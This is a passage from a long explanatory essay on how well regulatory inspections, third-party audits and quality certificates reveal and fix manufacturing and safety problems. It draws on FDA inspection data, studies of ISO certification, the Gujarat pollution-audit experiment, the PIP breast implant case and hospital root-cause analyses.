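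Inspections are a much broader sample, but the FDA doesn't choose them at random. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 3,732 drug and device inspections in fiscal 2025, of which 355 were "for cause", meaning the agency had a complaint or some other reason to suspect a problem. Macher found that a past OAI outcome made a plant 13% more likely to be inspected. The FDA also ran a pilot that searched 346 field alert reports, the notices firms file about quality problems in drugs already on the market. According to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Surveillance Office Using Predictive Analytics To Measure Pharmaceutical Quality*, the pilot showed that such reports can help direct inspectors to plants that tend to investigate root causes badly. Targeting those plants is a good use of inspectors' time, but it would raise the share of inspections that find bad investigations even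 if no plant had changed.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. In fiscal 2025, 8% of inspections in China ended in an OAI outcome, against 21.6% in the US. Chinese plants may be better, but the inspections also differed. Only 7 of the FDA's 218 drug and device inspections in China were for cause, compared with 260 of 2,740 in the US. The FDA has also tended to announce foreign inspections in advance, which gives plants time to tidy up. Congressional testimony from 2020, quoted by IntuitionLabs, put the notice at up to 12 weeks.

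Selection can also hide bad cases. Chen reports that none of the first 93 device inspections with posted results under the new rule ended in an OAI outcome, against 3.7% before it, but some OAI outcomes may not have been posted yet. FDA's *Inspections*, the dashboard page where the agency posts results, leaves out inspections still waiting for a final enforcement action. The worst inspections take longest to settle, and Chen's figures stop in mid-March, about six weeks after the rule took effect. This delay could explain the result even if the true rate is still 3.7%. Chance alone would produce 93 inspections without an OAI outcome only about 3% of the time at that rate.

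### Do cited plants get better?

Pitts told the conference that the leading citations have mostly stayed the same over the years. The same plants may never improve, or cited plants may improve while others get worse and are cited instead. Yearly totals fit both explanations.

The FDA publishes a little data on plants whose problems remain open. Agency staff analysed nearly 10,000 drug applications and supplements that arrived in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and required a factory assessment. Concerns about the factory held up about 12% of them. In more than half of those cases, the plant already had an OAI classification, or a provisional one, when the firm named it in the application. Inadequate investigations were one of three common citations behind these delays.

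Many firms therefore submitted applications that relied on plants with known, unresolved violations. The figure doesn't show how many plants had violations, because one plant can hold up dozens of applications. Congress requires the FDA to report how many facilities failed to take adequate corrective or preventive action after a Form 483, but only when the failure led staff to recommend withholding approval of an application. That count leaves out plants that failed to fix their problems but had no application under review.

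Most warning letters have no public resolution either. The FDA can send a close-out letter when it is satisfied with a firm's corrections. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 3,678 warning letters issued since January 2020, which found that only 431 firms, or 11.7%, had received a close-out letter, after an average of 486 days. The review wasn't limited to drug manufacturing, and some of the warning letters were recent. Some firms without a close-out letter have surely fixed their problems, but outsiders can't tell which.

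### Decay between inspections

Studies that follow the same plants through repeated inspections provide better evidence. In *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) used FDA inspection records from drug plants around the world to study how closely plants kept to the routines that maintain product quality. They found a widespread tendency for adherence to decay over time after an inspection, until the next inspection halts the decay. The amount of decay differed significantly between plants.

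Gopesh Anand blames complacency. He told the University of Illinois News Bureau in *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable* that people who repeat a task every day stop following every step, though they might be expected to get better at it. This happened at drug makers even though the law requires them to follow their routines and lapses can hurt patients.

The statistical model used the logarithm of the time since the last inspection, so going from one year to two has the same effect as going from two years to four, and a plant slips fastest soon after the investigators leave. If the model's built-in assumption is roughly right, an inspection every two years would catch a plant after much of the slide had already happened.

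In the study, mergers also appeared to cause decay, while acquisitions appeared to halt it. Anand suggests that a merger distracts staff with power struggles and fears of losing their jobs, whereas an acquired plant usually gets a healthier owner with better quality controls. But Sun's takeover of Ranbaxy did not prevent the Mohali plant from failing an inspection seven years later.

The Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014) reports that larger firms with several plants saw less decay than firms with only one. The trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing adds, in its account of the study, that the plants with the best records had senior managers who treated the routines as non-negotiable, even under pressure over cost or delivery, and who ran their own compliance checks. The researchers recommend such "internal renewals", including frequent observation of how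 people work and mock inspections that involve senior managers.

In a commentary published by the same institute, the economist Richard Manning notes that the study could not show how to avoid lapses. The study did not separate injectable drugs, which are harder to make, from pills, and its data did not allow comparisons beyond the US and Europe. A later *Erratum* also reversed the sign of one coefficient, from −0.037 to 0.037. That coefficient measures how the effect of time varies with the outcome of the previous inspection, so the correction reverses one comparison between groups of plants but does not change the estimate for time itself.

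A deeper problem is that the researchers had data only from FDA inspections. They inferred the decline between visits from what investigators found at the next one, and the timing of that visit was not random. The FDA warns users of its dashboard not to treat the time since a plant's last inspection as a measure of quality, because it visits riskier plants more often. If so, plants with long gaps between inspections should be better than average, which would hide decay and make the finding of decline stronger evidence. But the FDA may also return to a plant after a long gap because someone complained, and then it would find problems that look like decay. It isn't obvious which bias is larger.

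Inspections may also improve behavior only temporarily. Pitts says that at first "everyone will be on their best behavior", but that staff then forget and return to their normal routine while investigators are still watching. Investigators who stay long enough can see that routine, but those who spend a day on the paperwork may not.

The FDA stopped most of its inspections during the pandemic, which provided another test. Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, and colleagues studied inspections from 2012 to 2022 and found that plants followed the rules less closely when more time had passed since their last inspection (Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*). This supports the earlier study with newer data.

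The share of inspections with OAI outcomes also about doubled between 2019 and 2021, according to The FDA Group's *New Study Finds FDA's Inspection Pause May Have Compromised Drug Quality*. In 2019 it was 14% for domestic inspections and 9% for foreign ones. Cuddy and colleagues suggest that the FDA had changed how it chose which plants to inspect, which could have produced the increase even if conditions at the plants had not worsened.

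Suppose 10% of plants are bad, and the FDA normally visits 500 at random and finds 50 bad ones. In the pandemic it can make only 100 visits. It chooses 50 plants at random and finds 5 bad ones. It chooses the other 50 from a list of suspects, 30% of which are bad, and finds 15 more. The rate of bad outcomes has doubled to 20%, though no plant has gotten worse. The association between elapsed time and adherence is therefore better evidence of decay than the jump in OAI outcomes.

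### Which failures firms learn from

Decay concerns rules that people know they should follow. Anand and Mukherjee (2024), in *Learning from Failures*, asked whether firms learn less from breaking such rules than from discovering something they didn't know. They followed 108 publicly traded US drug and device makers from 2000 to 2016. These firms had 7,984 recalls, an average of more than four per firm per year.

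The researchers sorted the recalls into two groups by text analysis of the recall documents. They used process-related recalls as a proxy for slip-ups, in which the firm knew what to do but failed to do it, and design-related recalls as a proxy for knowledge gaps, in which the firm did not know it was making a mistake. They then tested whether each kind of recall led to better performance later, using negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce.

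Firms learned more from design-related recalls than from slip-ups, which did not improve their performance in preventing later failures, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Firms learn more from 'knowledge-gap' failures than mere 'slip-ups'*. Firms with more patents and higher past research spending learned more from design-related recalls than other firms did. Ujjal Kumar Mukherjee suggests that firms may learn poorly from slip-ups because they aren't spurred to act, or because they try but find slip-ups harder to reduce.

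If firms aren't trying to make corrective action work, a regulator or a customer can push them to, but if they are trying and failing, more pressure may only produce more training records.

Another possibility is that some of the slip-ups in the study were design faults that the firms had misdiagnosed. The classification depends on recall documents, and firms are often wrong about the causes of their own failures. The worn gasket in the invented bottling plant would look like a slip-up in a recall notice, although the underlying problem was an unnoticed gap in the refit procedure. K.C. Pharmaceuticals likewise offered retraining for a problem that lay partly in the design of its filling line. Firms would learn little from misdiagnosed failures because they had fixed the wrong thing.

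Recalls are an imperfect measure of learning. A firm that improves its investigations may find more defects and recall more products for a while, which would look like a failure to learn. A firm that gets worse at finding defects could have fewer recalls. The study also pools drugs and devices and follows whole companies, so it can't show whether a particular plant had the same fault again.

### Whether harsher outcomes help

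If outside pressure makes plants improve, a harsher inspection outcome should lead to fewer problems later. *Drug Shortages* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, seemed to find a downside to harsher outcomes. The GAO studied shortages of sterile injectable drugs for infections and heart conditions from 2012 to 2014. Shortages were strongly associated with three factors: a fall in the number of suppliers, a warning letter for violating manufacturing standards sent to at least one plant making the drug, and the sale of a generic version.

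A badly run plant is likely both to receive warning letters and to have production breakdowns, so the association would appear even if the letters did no harm. The GAO's work gives some support to this explanation. It looked at seven plants that had received warning letters and were linked to widespread shortages, and all seven had shown earlier signs of trouble complying with the standards. The FDA's demands could also slow production, since a plant that has to stop a line to redesign it will ship fewer vials.

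Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, tried to separate the two explanations with instrumental variables. An instrumental variable changes a plant's chance of a bad outcome but has no other connection with later shortages. One example might be whether a plant happens to draw a strict investigator. Researchers can then compare plants that differ in that luck to estimate the effect of the outcome itself instead of the effect of being badly run.

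The team used this method and found that OAI outcomes reduced the risk of later shortages. It combined about 20 years of FDA inspection data, obtained through a freedom-of-information request, with shortage records from the University of Utah. *Unfavorable FDA inspection outcomes associated with fewer future drug shortages* (Gies Business, 2025) reports that plants were 77.2% less likely to have a shortage in the 12 months after a voluntary-action outcome, and 96.4% less likely after an OAI outcome. If a plant would otherwise have had a 10% chance of a shortage, that chance would fall to about 2.3% after a voluntary-action outcome and 0.4% after an OAI outcome.

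Iris Wang's explanation is that an inspection exposes a plant's quality problems and the plant then fixes its processes, which also makes production more reliable. If this is right, it is encouraging for corrective action, because the demands that follow a bad inspection lead plants to fix problems as well as produce paperwork.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. For the estimate to be right, an OAI outcome would have to prevent nearly all shortages at the affected plants, but some shortages have causes that an inspection can't affect, such as a jump in demand. The method also fails if the instrument affects shortages other than through the final classification. The strict investigator in the example might also write a longer Form 483 or press managers harder during the visit, and either could improve the plant whatever the classification.

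Fewer shortages might also result from the FDA's efforts to protect supply, such as its exemptions from import bans. A plant could keep supplying a drug under an exemption without having repaired anything. Instrumental variables can't rule out this explanation, because the FDA makes these efforts in response to the bad outcome.

The two studies also measured different things. The GAO examined warning letters and the supply of particular injectable drugs, while Wang and colleagues examined inspection outcomes and shortages at plants. The GAO could be right that warning letters and shortages go together even if Wang and colleagues are right that bad outcomes reduce shortages, because plants with serious violations may have more shortages than other plants but fewer than they would have had without an inspection. Wang and colleagues also describe OAI outcomes as exceedingly rare, but 18% of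 drug inspections in fiscal 2025 ended in one. Their effect may be smaller now that plants with less extreme problems receive them.

The studies of inspections, recalls and shortages suggest that outside pressure can improve a plant, that the improvement fades, and that firms learn least from the slip-ups they repeat. None of the researchers directly observed whether a plant had removed a root cause. If the invented bottling plant replaced its gasket a week before an inspection but left the valve off the maintenance schedule, investigators would find a clean line, and the plant might go a year or two without a recall or a missed delivery. The plant would have improved by every measure in these studies until the new gasket wore out.

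## Whether certified organisations perform better

Plants choose whether to seek a certificate and hire the auditor who awards it, whereas FDA inspections are compulsory. A good test of a certificate's value is therefore how its holders do when someone else inspects them. In *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, Gray, Anand and Roth (2015) used FDA inspection records to compare how well certified and uncertified medical device plants followed their processes. ISO 9000 is a family of general quality-management standards, and ISO 13485, the device standard, began as a supplement to it. Gray and Anand had also worked on the study of decay between inspections, which used FDA inspection records too.

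Plants certified in the standard's early years complied significantly better than similar plants without a certificate. The advantage was smaller for plants certified later, and compliance declined over time after certification.

The setting favoured certificates. When the FDA revised its device rule in 1996, it worked with an ISO committee to make the rule consistent with ISO 9001, the standard in the family that auditors certify against, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). Under that rule, FDA investigators looked for much the same things that a certified plant's auditor had already checked. A certificate would presumably predict less in an industry where inspectors and auditors check very different things.

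The researchers had to match the plants because certified and uncertified plants differ in other ways. For example, 80 of 100 large plants and 20 of 100 small ones might hold certificates, and investigators might find serious problems at 10% of large plants and 30% of small ones, whether or not they are certified. Investigators would then find serious problems at 14% of certified plants and 26% of uncertified ones, so the certificate would appear to cut the rate of serious problems almost in half despite having no effect. The difference would disappear if researchers compared each certified plant only with an uncertified plant of the same size.

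Gray and colleagues matched plants on several observable factors, but they could not match on unrecorded ones, such as how much a plant's manager cares about procedures. A manager who cares about them is likely both to seek a certificate early and to do well in inspections. Some of the early adopters' advantage may have come from managers who would have run a good plant without a certificate.

Late adopters often have a different motive. In a paper on the 2000 edition of ISO 9001, FDA staff wrote that device makers might want certification because customers such as hospitals, clinics and doctors demand it. The staff saw "no safety or quality benefit" in a device maker completely rearranging its documents and systems to fit the new edition's layout. A firm that needs a certificate mainly to keep a hospital's business might make little change beyond that rearrangement.

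Late adopters could also have had a smaller advantage because the uncertified plants improved. As a standard spreads, consultants and staff who change jobs carry its methods to plants that never apply for a certificate. Late adopters would then be as good as early ones but would be compared with better uncertified plants. On either explanation, a buyer learns less from a certificate once certificates are common.

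Decay probably doesn't explain the difference between early and late adopters, because the early ones had more time to slip. The decay is still discouraging, because certificate holders normally face an audit every year. In the earlier study of drug plants, an FDA inspection halted the decline for a while. Plants may prepare hardest for their first certification audit, or managers may worry less about a return visit from an auditor they pay than from an FDA investigator.

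### Safer firms or safer management

Certified firms may perform better because good firms seek certification (a selection effect) or because certification improves firms (a treatment effect). Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, estimated both effects for OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard that became the basis for ISO 45001. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016, from some of the world's largest certification bodies, with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual US workplaces.

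Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced total cases by an estimated 20%, and cases involving a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

The researchers estimated the effect with propensity score matching, which uses each workplace's known characteristics to calculate its chance of seeking a certificate. Certified workplaces are then compared with uncertified ones that had a similar chance. The researchers also subtracted the change in injuries at the matched uncertified workplaces from the change at the certified ones, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes any trend that affected both groups, such as safer machinery.

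The table below uses the study's 20% effect, but the other numbers are invented. Each row is a group of 100 workplaces, and injuries are falling by 10% everywhere for reasons unrelated to certification.

| Group of 100 workplaces | Cases in the year before | Cases in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Typical uncertified workplaces | 1,000 | 900 |
| Uncertified workplaces matched to the certified ones | 800 | 720 |
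| Certified workplaces | 800 | 576 |

In the second year, the certified workplaces have 324 fewer cases than typical uncertified ones, a gap of 36%. Selection accounts for 180 of the 324, because safer workplaces sought the certificate, and certification prevented the other 144.

A customer choosing between suppliers can rely on the full 36%, whatever its cause. A government that made the certificate compulsory could expect 20% at most, because a certificate that everyone must hold can't be used to identify the safer workplaces. The effect might be smaller still, since the 20% comes from workplaces that volunteered, and firms forced to certify may put in less effort.

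Employers record their own injuries, which could bias the result either way. A workplace with a new safety system may start recording minor injuries it used to miss, which would make the study understate the benefit. Managers who have just paid for a certificate may also discourage workers from reporting injuries, which would make the study overstate it. The slightly larger fall in injuries that changed someone's duties is weak evidence against such discouragement, because those injuries are probably harder to leave out of the records than small cuts.

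Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* presents the results as applying to all such systems. Bureau Veritas sells safety certification, and the study covered only US workplaces and one standard. In Spain, firms in more accident-prone industries have tended to seek the same certificate, and certification has been only loosely associated with lower accident rates. Firms that seek certification can therefore start out either more or less accident-prone than others, and a customer who relied on the US result in Spain could be misled.

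*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also reports favourable results, for 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges. It used an event study, which compares a firm's results after an event with those otherwise expected. Safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved after certification. The gains were larger at firms with more complex operations and at firms whose production steps were more tightly coupled, so that trouble at one step quickly reaches the next.

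A management system would plausibly help most where many people have to coordinate. But firms choose when to certify. A company that replaces its managers, buys new equipment and seeks a safety certificate in the same year may improve on all four measures, and an event study would attribute to the certificate some of the improvement caused by the other changes. The improvement in sales and profit is a reason to suspect that this happened, although fewer accidents could also raise productivity.

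An average effect can also hide firms that adopt a standard only symbolically, which is a form of decoupling. If four in five certified workplaces cut injuries by 25% and the fifth files the paperwork but changes nothing, the average reduction is 20%. All five hold the same certificate, so a buyer can't use it to identify the fifth. The 20% average is therefore much less reassuring to someone who depends on one certified supplier than to someone who buys from hundreds.

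Injuries are common enough that researchers can detect a 20% reduction. A refinery may have an explosion only once in decades, and a certified refinery could halve its sprains and cuts without changing its risk of an explosion. The results for OHSAS 18001 are good evidence that a management system can reduce common harms. Neither study examined whether the firms were better at finding root causes, though if they were, fewer injuries would be a plausible result.

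### When auditors stop depending on their clients

If some certificates are worth much less than others, a strict auditor should be able to tell them apart. Whether auditors are strict may depend on who pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, and the researchers point out that certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has the same basic arrangement.

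The scheme limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each audit firm to three consecutive years with the same client, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required samples.

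The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers put about half in a control group that kept the old system. For the other half, they changed the auditor's position in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
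- Engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants, which were still audited under the old system and whose auditors didn't know this might happen. The auditors reported that only 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, while the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading keeps a plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low. The colleges found only 19% in that range.

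Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as non-compliant, one can also use these figures to estimate how strong a passing report is as evidence of compliance.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings actually within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
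| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a passing reading was true | about 66% | about 92% |

Under the old system, a reading had a 56% chance of being within the limit if nothing was known about the plant. A passing report raised that to only 66%, so it was very weak evidence. Under the new system, a passing report raised the chance from 62% to 92%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and the same auditor reported higher pollution at plants under the new system. The difference was therefore not simply due to better people taking over the work. Some false reporting continued, however. Auditors under the new system reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for suspended particles, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

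The plants also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at control plants, with the reductions concentrated among the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The regulator punished extreme violations severely, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had not acted on them.

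The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher pay and a bribe too, and rechecks alone would do little if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. They also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further.

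The 29% figure doesn't carry over directly to ISO certificates. Gujarat's audit market was unusually dysfunctional, with prices below the cost of the work and a regulator that had largely stopped relying on the reports. The reform would also be harder to copy for management systems, because two honest auditors can read the same corrective action file and disagree about whether the investigation went deep enough, whereas two teams that sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. A programme of rechecks would need something a second auditor can verify, such as whether a fault came back after the firm closed the case.

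### A certified maker of breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, held a certificate for its quality system while it filled breast implants with a different silicone gel from the one in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, issued the certificate as a notified body, a private organisation that an EU government has designated to assess products. Cour de cassation (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, records that TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. It also records that the criminal investigation found PIP had used the unauthorised gel from October 2002.

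French health inspectors discovered the substitution when they visited the factory in March 2010. The health ministry recommended that women have the implants removed as a precaution, because the implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. PIP went into liquidation that month, and a court later convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), PIP gave the auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and systematically concealed any evidence that it had substituted other raw materials. TÜV describes its job as verifying the manufacturer's procedures, not testing finished implants. The French criminal courts accepted that PIP had defrauded TÜV as well as the patients.

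But there was evidence in the purchasing department's records, which TÜV's auditors acknowledged having checked. PIP's purchases of the approved gel fell abruptly from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. If the auditors had compared the gel purchases with the number of implants, as FDA investigators compared logs at Mohali and Ava, they could have seen that the two didn't match.

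TÜV argued in court that the comparison would have been difficult. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, separate one kind of implant from PIP's other products, and allow for stock left over from earlier years. TÜV said no auditor would do this without a reason for suspicion, and that it had none. It cited an official report that the rupture rate of PIP's implants had stayed near 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, about average for the industry, and had risen only at the end of 2009. The implants' safety record would therefore have given little warning during most of the fraud.

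Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000, and a German court referred questions about EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court held that a notified body, as EU law calls a device certifier, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or study a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that the certifier's role exists to protect patients, but that national law determines when they can claim damages.

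Under this rule, an auditor may see the warning sign only after doing the check that the sign is supposed to trigger. French courts disagreed about how to apply the rule to PIP. According to a notice from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV's German and French companies professionally liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021, the Aix court held TÜV liable in a separate case. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) described this as the first such ruling by an appeal court.

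In that case, the Cour de cassation treated the mismatch between gel and implants as an obvious anomaly, because the auditors had already checked the purchasing records. The mismatch suggested that the implants might not comply and justified an unannounced visit. The audit that should have revealed it took place from 24 to 26 November 2004, more than five years before the French inspectors arrived.

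The judges nevertheless overturned part of the decision. The appeal court had held that TÜV's failures were why PIP's implants carried the certification mark from April 2001 to March 2010, although it had also found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have caught it in November 2004. Accounts of the outcome therefore differed. TÜV stressed that the judges had quashed all or part of several appeal judgments and sent the case to a court in Lyon, whereas Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the French courts had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability.

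Fraud is different from a badly run investigation, and most certified firms with recurring faults aren't hiding a second raw material. But the PIP case shows how little a procedural audit can reveal if the firm controls what the auditor sees. The approved procedures could be sound because they described implants that PIP wasn't making. Since the auditors weren't testing implants, their best chance of catching the fraud was to compare records that PIP kept for different purposes.

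### Why the FDA adopted ISO 13485 but refused its certificates

The FDA treats a standard differently from a certificate of compliance with it. It replaced most of its own device rule with ISO 13485, which many manufacturers already had to meet to sell abroad. It estimated that the change would save a net amount of about $532 million a year.

Several commenters then asked why the FDA, if it trusts the standard, wouldn't accept a certificate of conformity to it in place of an inspection. In its final rule, the agency states that it will not rely on ISO 13485 certificates for oversight or accept one as a substitute for inspecting a plant. It also doesn't require manufacturers to get one.

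The agency objects mainly because it doesn't supervise ordinary certification auditors or evaluate their reports. It also can't be sure that they check legal duties outside the standard, such as those covering recalls and the reporting of injuries and device malfunctions to the FDA. And it regards inspecting manufacturers as its own obligation, which an outside organisation's certificate doesn't fulfil.

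These objections don't show that certified plants are worse than others, or even that they are no better. Gray and colleagues found an advantage for early adopters, which is compatible with the FDA's policy. A certificate can be evidence that a plant is more likely to perform well and still be too weak to justify skipping an inspection, particularly when the regulator can't see what the auditor found.

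The FDA has been willing to use audits when it can see the findings. In 2012 it set up a pilot programme in which manufacturers could submit the full report of an ISO 13485 audit. If the report was good enough, the FDA could remove the plant from its routine inspection plan for a year. The agency concluded that it was feasible to use such reports in place of routine inspections, and it later closed the pilot.

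The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), which the FDA runs with regulators from four other countries, is now the partial exception. A single audit covers ISO 13485 and the extra requirements of the participating countries. The regulators assess auditing organisations before letting them take part, and the FDA oversees them afterwards. The FDA may accept the audit report, but not the certificate, in place of a routine surveillance inspection.

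Participation in MDSAP is voluntary, and the programme doesn't cover combination products, such as devices sold with a drug inside. *February 2, 2026 Is Quickly Approaching* (2024), a guide to the new rule by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that only MDSAP participants will remain exempt from routine inspections. A plant with only an ordinary ISO 13485 certificate remains subject to routine FDA inspections.

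Like the Gujarat reform, MDSAP has someone other than the client supervise the auditors. But manufacturers still hire and pay the auditors, and the programme has no equivalent of the second team that repeated a random fifth of the measurements in Gujarat. The Gujarat experiment can't show whether supervision alone would have been enough. The old system there also let the regulator disqualify dishonest auditors, yet most false reports went unpunished, so much depends on how closely regulators check the work.

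Giving the regulator more documents can also change what firms write in them. FDA reasons that its new access to internal audits adds no burden because manufacturers must already show them to other regulators. Morgan Lewis advises firms to keep these reports factual and avoid unnecessary characterisations such as "The company is not compliant". This is sensible legal advice, and a precise description of a fault is more useful than a sweeping judgment. But internal auditors who avoid writing that the company is breaking the rules may find it harder to persuade managers to fix the problem.

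## What organisations do after audits and investigations

An audit or investigation makes work safer only if the organisation changes something afterwards. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae sorted 327 corrective actions from safety audits by what each would change. Most would change documents in the safety management system, and few would change a physical hazard or the way people worked.

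This has a fairly innocent explanation. An auditor who spends most of a visit reading files will mostly find faults in files, and the obvious remedy for an out-of-date form is a new form. A corrected form also carries the same weight in the count as a new saw guard, although one guard may prevent more injuries than fifty forms.

Hutchinson and colleagues offer a less innocent explanation, that audits reassure managers instead of fixing serious problems. The idea comes from sociology. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them. A school with the usual committees and policies looks legitimate whether or not they improve the teaching. If the formal rules get in the way of the work, the school can decouple the two by keeping the rules on paper while teachers work differently in practice.

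In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors can rarely check all of an organisation's work, so they check its system for controlling that work. The organisation then puts effort into making the system easy to audit, and a good result reassures everyone, including people who have never seen the work. BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, fits this account. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP's audits had focused on whether the legally required management systems were in place. The panel saw little sign that BP had used the audits to make sure those systems worked.

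Meyer, Rowan and Power offered interpretations, and a count of corrective actions can't confirm them. Auditors who read too many files would produce the same 327 actions. To test the comfort theory, researchers would need to measure how safe managers think a plant is before and after an audit, then compare those opinions with the plant's actual hazards. The repeat pollution readings in Gujarat did show a gap between audit reports and actual pollution, but who hired and paid the auditors could explain much of it.

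### How researchers grade remedies

Investigators who start with an injured patient are more likely than auditors to find a fault in the work itself. Hospitals commonly use root cause analysis, in which a small team reconstructs what happened, identifies causes and recommends changes. Researchers often grade these changes on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system. A change generally ranks higher if it depends less on staff remembering or complying.

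Suppose a nurse connects a feeding tube to a patient's intravenous line. Training nurses to trace every tube is a weak remedy because a tired nurse can still forget. A checklist is a medium remedy because it prompts the nurse at the right moment, but the nurse still has to use it. A strong remedy is a feeding tube connector that doesn't fit an intravenous line.

*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) extracted 4,579 recommendations from 11 studies of hospital investigations and could place 3,262 of them on the scale.

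| Grade | Examples | Share of graded recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Standard equipment, changes to the building, controls that block an error, simpler processes | 6.8% |
| Medium | Checklists, software changes, more staff, revised policies, audits | 28.2% |
| Weak | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | 65.0% |

Training made up 39% of the graded recommendations, and new or revised policies and procedures made up another 30%. New devices, controls that block an error, and changes to buildings together made up only 3%.

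The remaining 1,317 recommendations did not fit the scale. About half, such as "provide counseling", were too vague to classify. Another 500 were changes to a process or routine, which could be strong or weak depending on the details. Even if all 500 were strong, the share of strong recommendations would rise only to 19%.

### What hospital investigators recommend

Health systems differ greatly in ways the pooled figures don't show. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded every recommendation from 227 investigations of the most serious incidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia. In 72% of the investigations, the team made no strong recommendation. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, also graded every recommendation from 214 investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, where training and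 education made up 61% of all recommendations.

Teams inside a hospital may lack the skill or independence to recommend anything stronger, but England's national investigators should have both. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which later became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, was separate from the hospitals it investigated and took its methods from industries such as aviation. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) graded 39 of its recommendations from 2021 and 2022 and rated none of them strong.

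| Investigations | Recommendations graded | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2010–2015 (Hibbert and colleagues) | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Hong Kong, 2016–2018 (Kwok and colleagues) | 760 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| England, national body, 2021–2022 (Peerally and colleagues) | 39 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

Victoria looks much better than Hong Kong, but the grading scale probably overstates its results. The scale counts writing a new policy as weak but revising an old one as medium. Reviewing or improving policies and other documents was one of the two most common kinds of recommendation in Victoria, so many of its medium remedies were probably paperwork too. The grading also involves judgment. The two main reviewers in Hong Kong achieved about 65% of the agreement possible beyond chance, and they settled the remaining disagreements by discussion or with a third reviewer.

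Nobody has shown that the scale predicts whether incidents recur, which is a more basic problem. Lea and colleagues found little empirical support for such scales in health care, and none of their 11 studies reported recurrence comprehensively. Some of the rankings are also hard to defend. "Tangible involvement by leadership" counts as strong and ranks above a checklist, although a manager can lose interest as quickly as a nurse forgets a training session.

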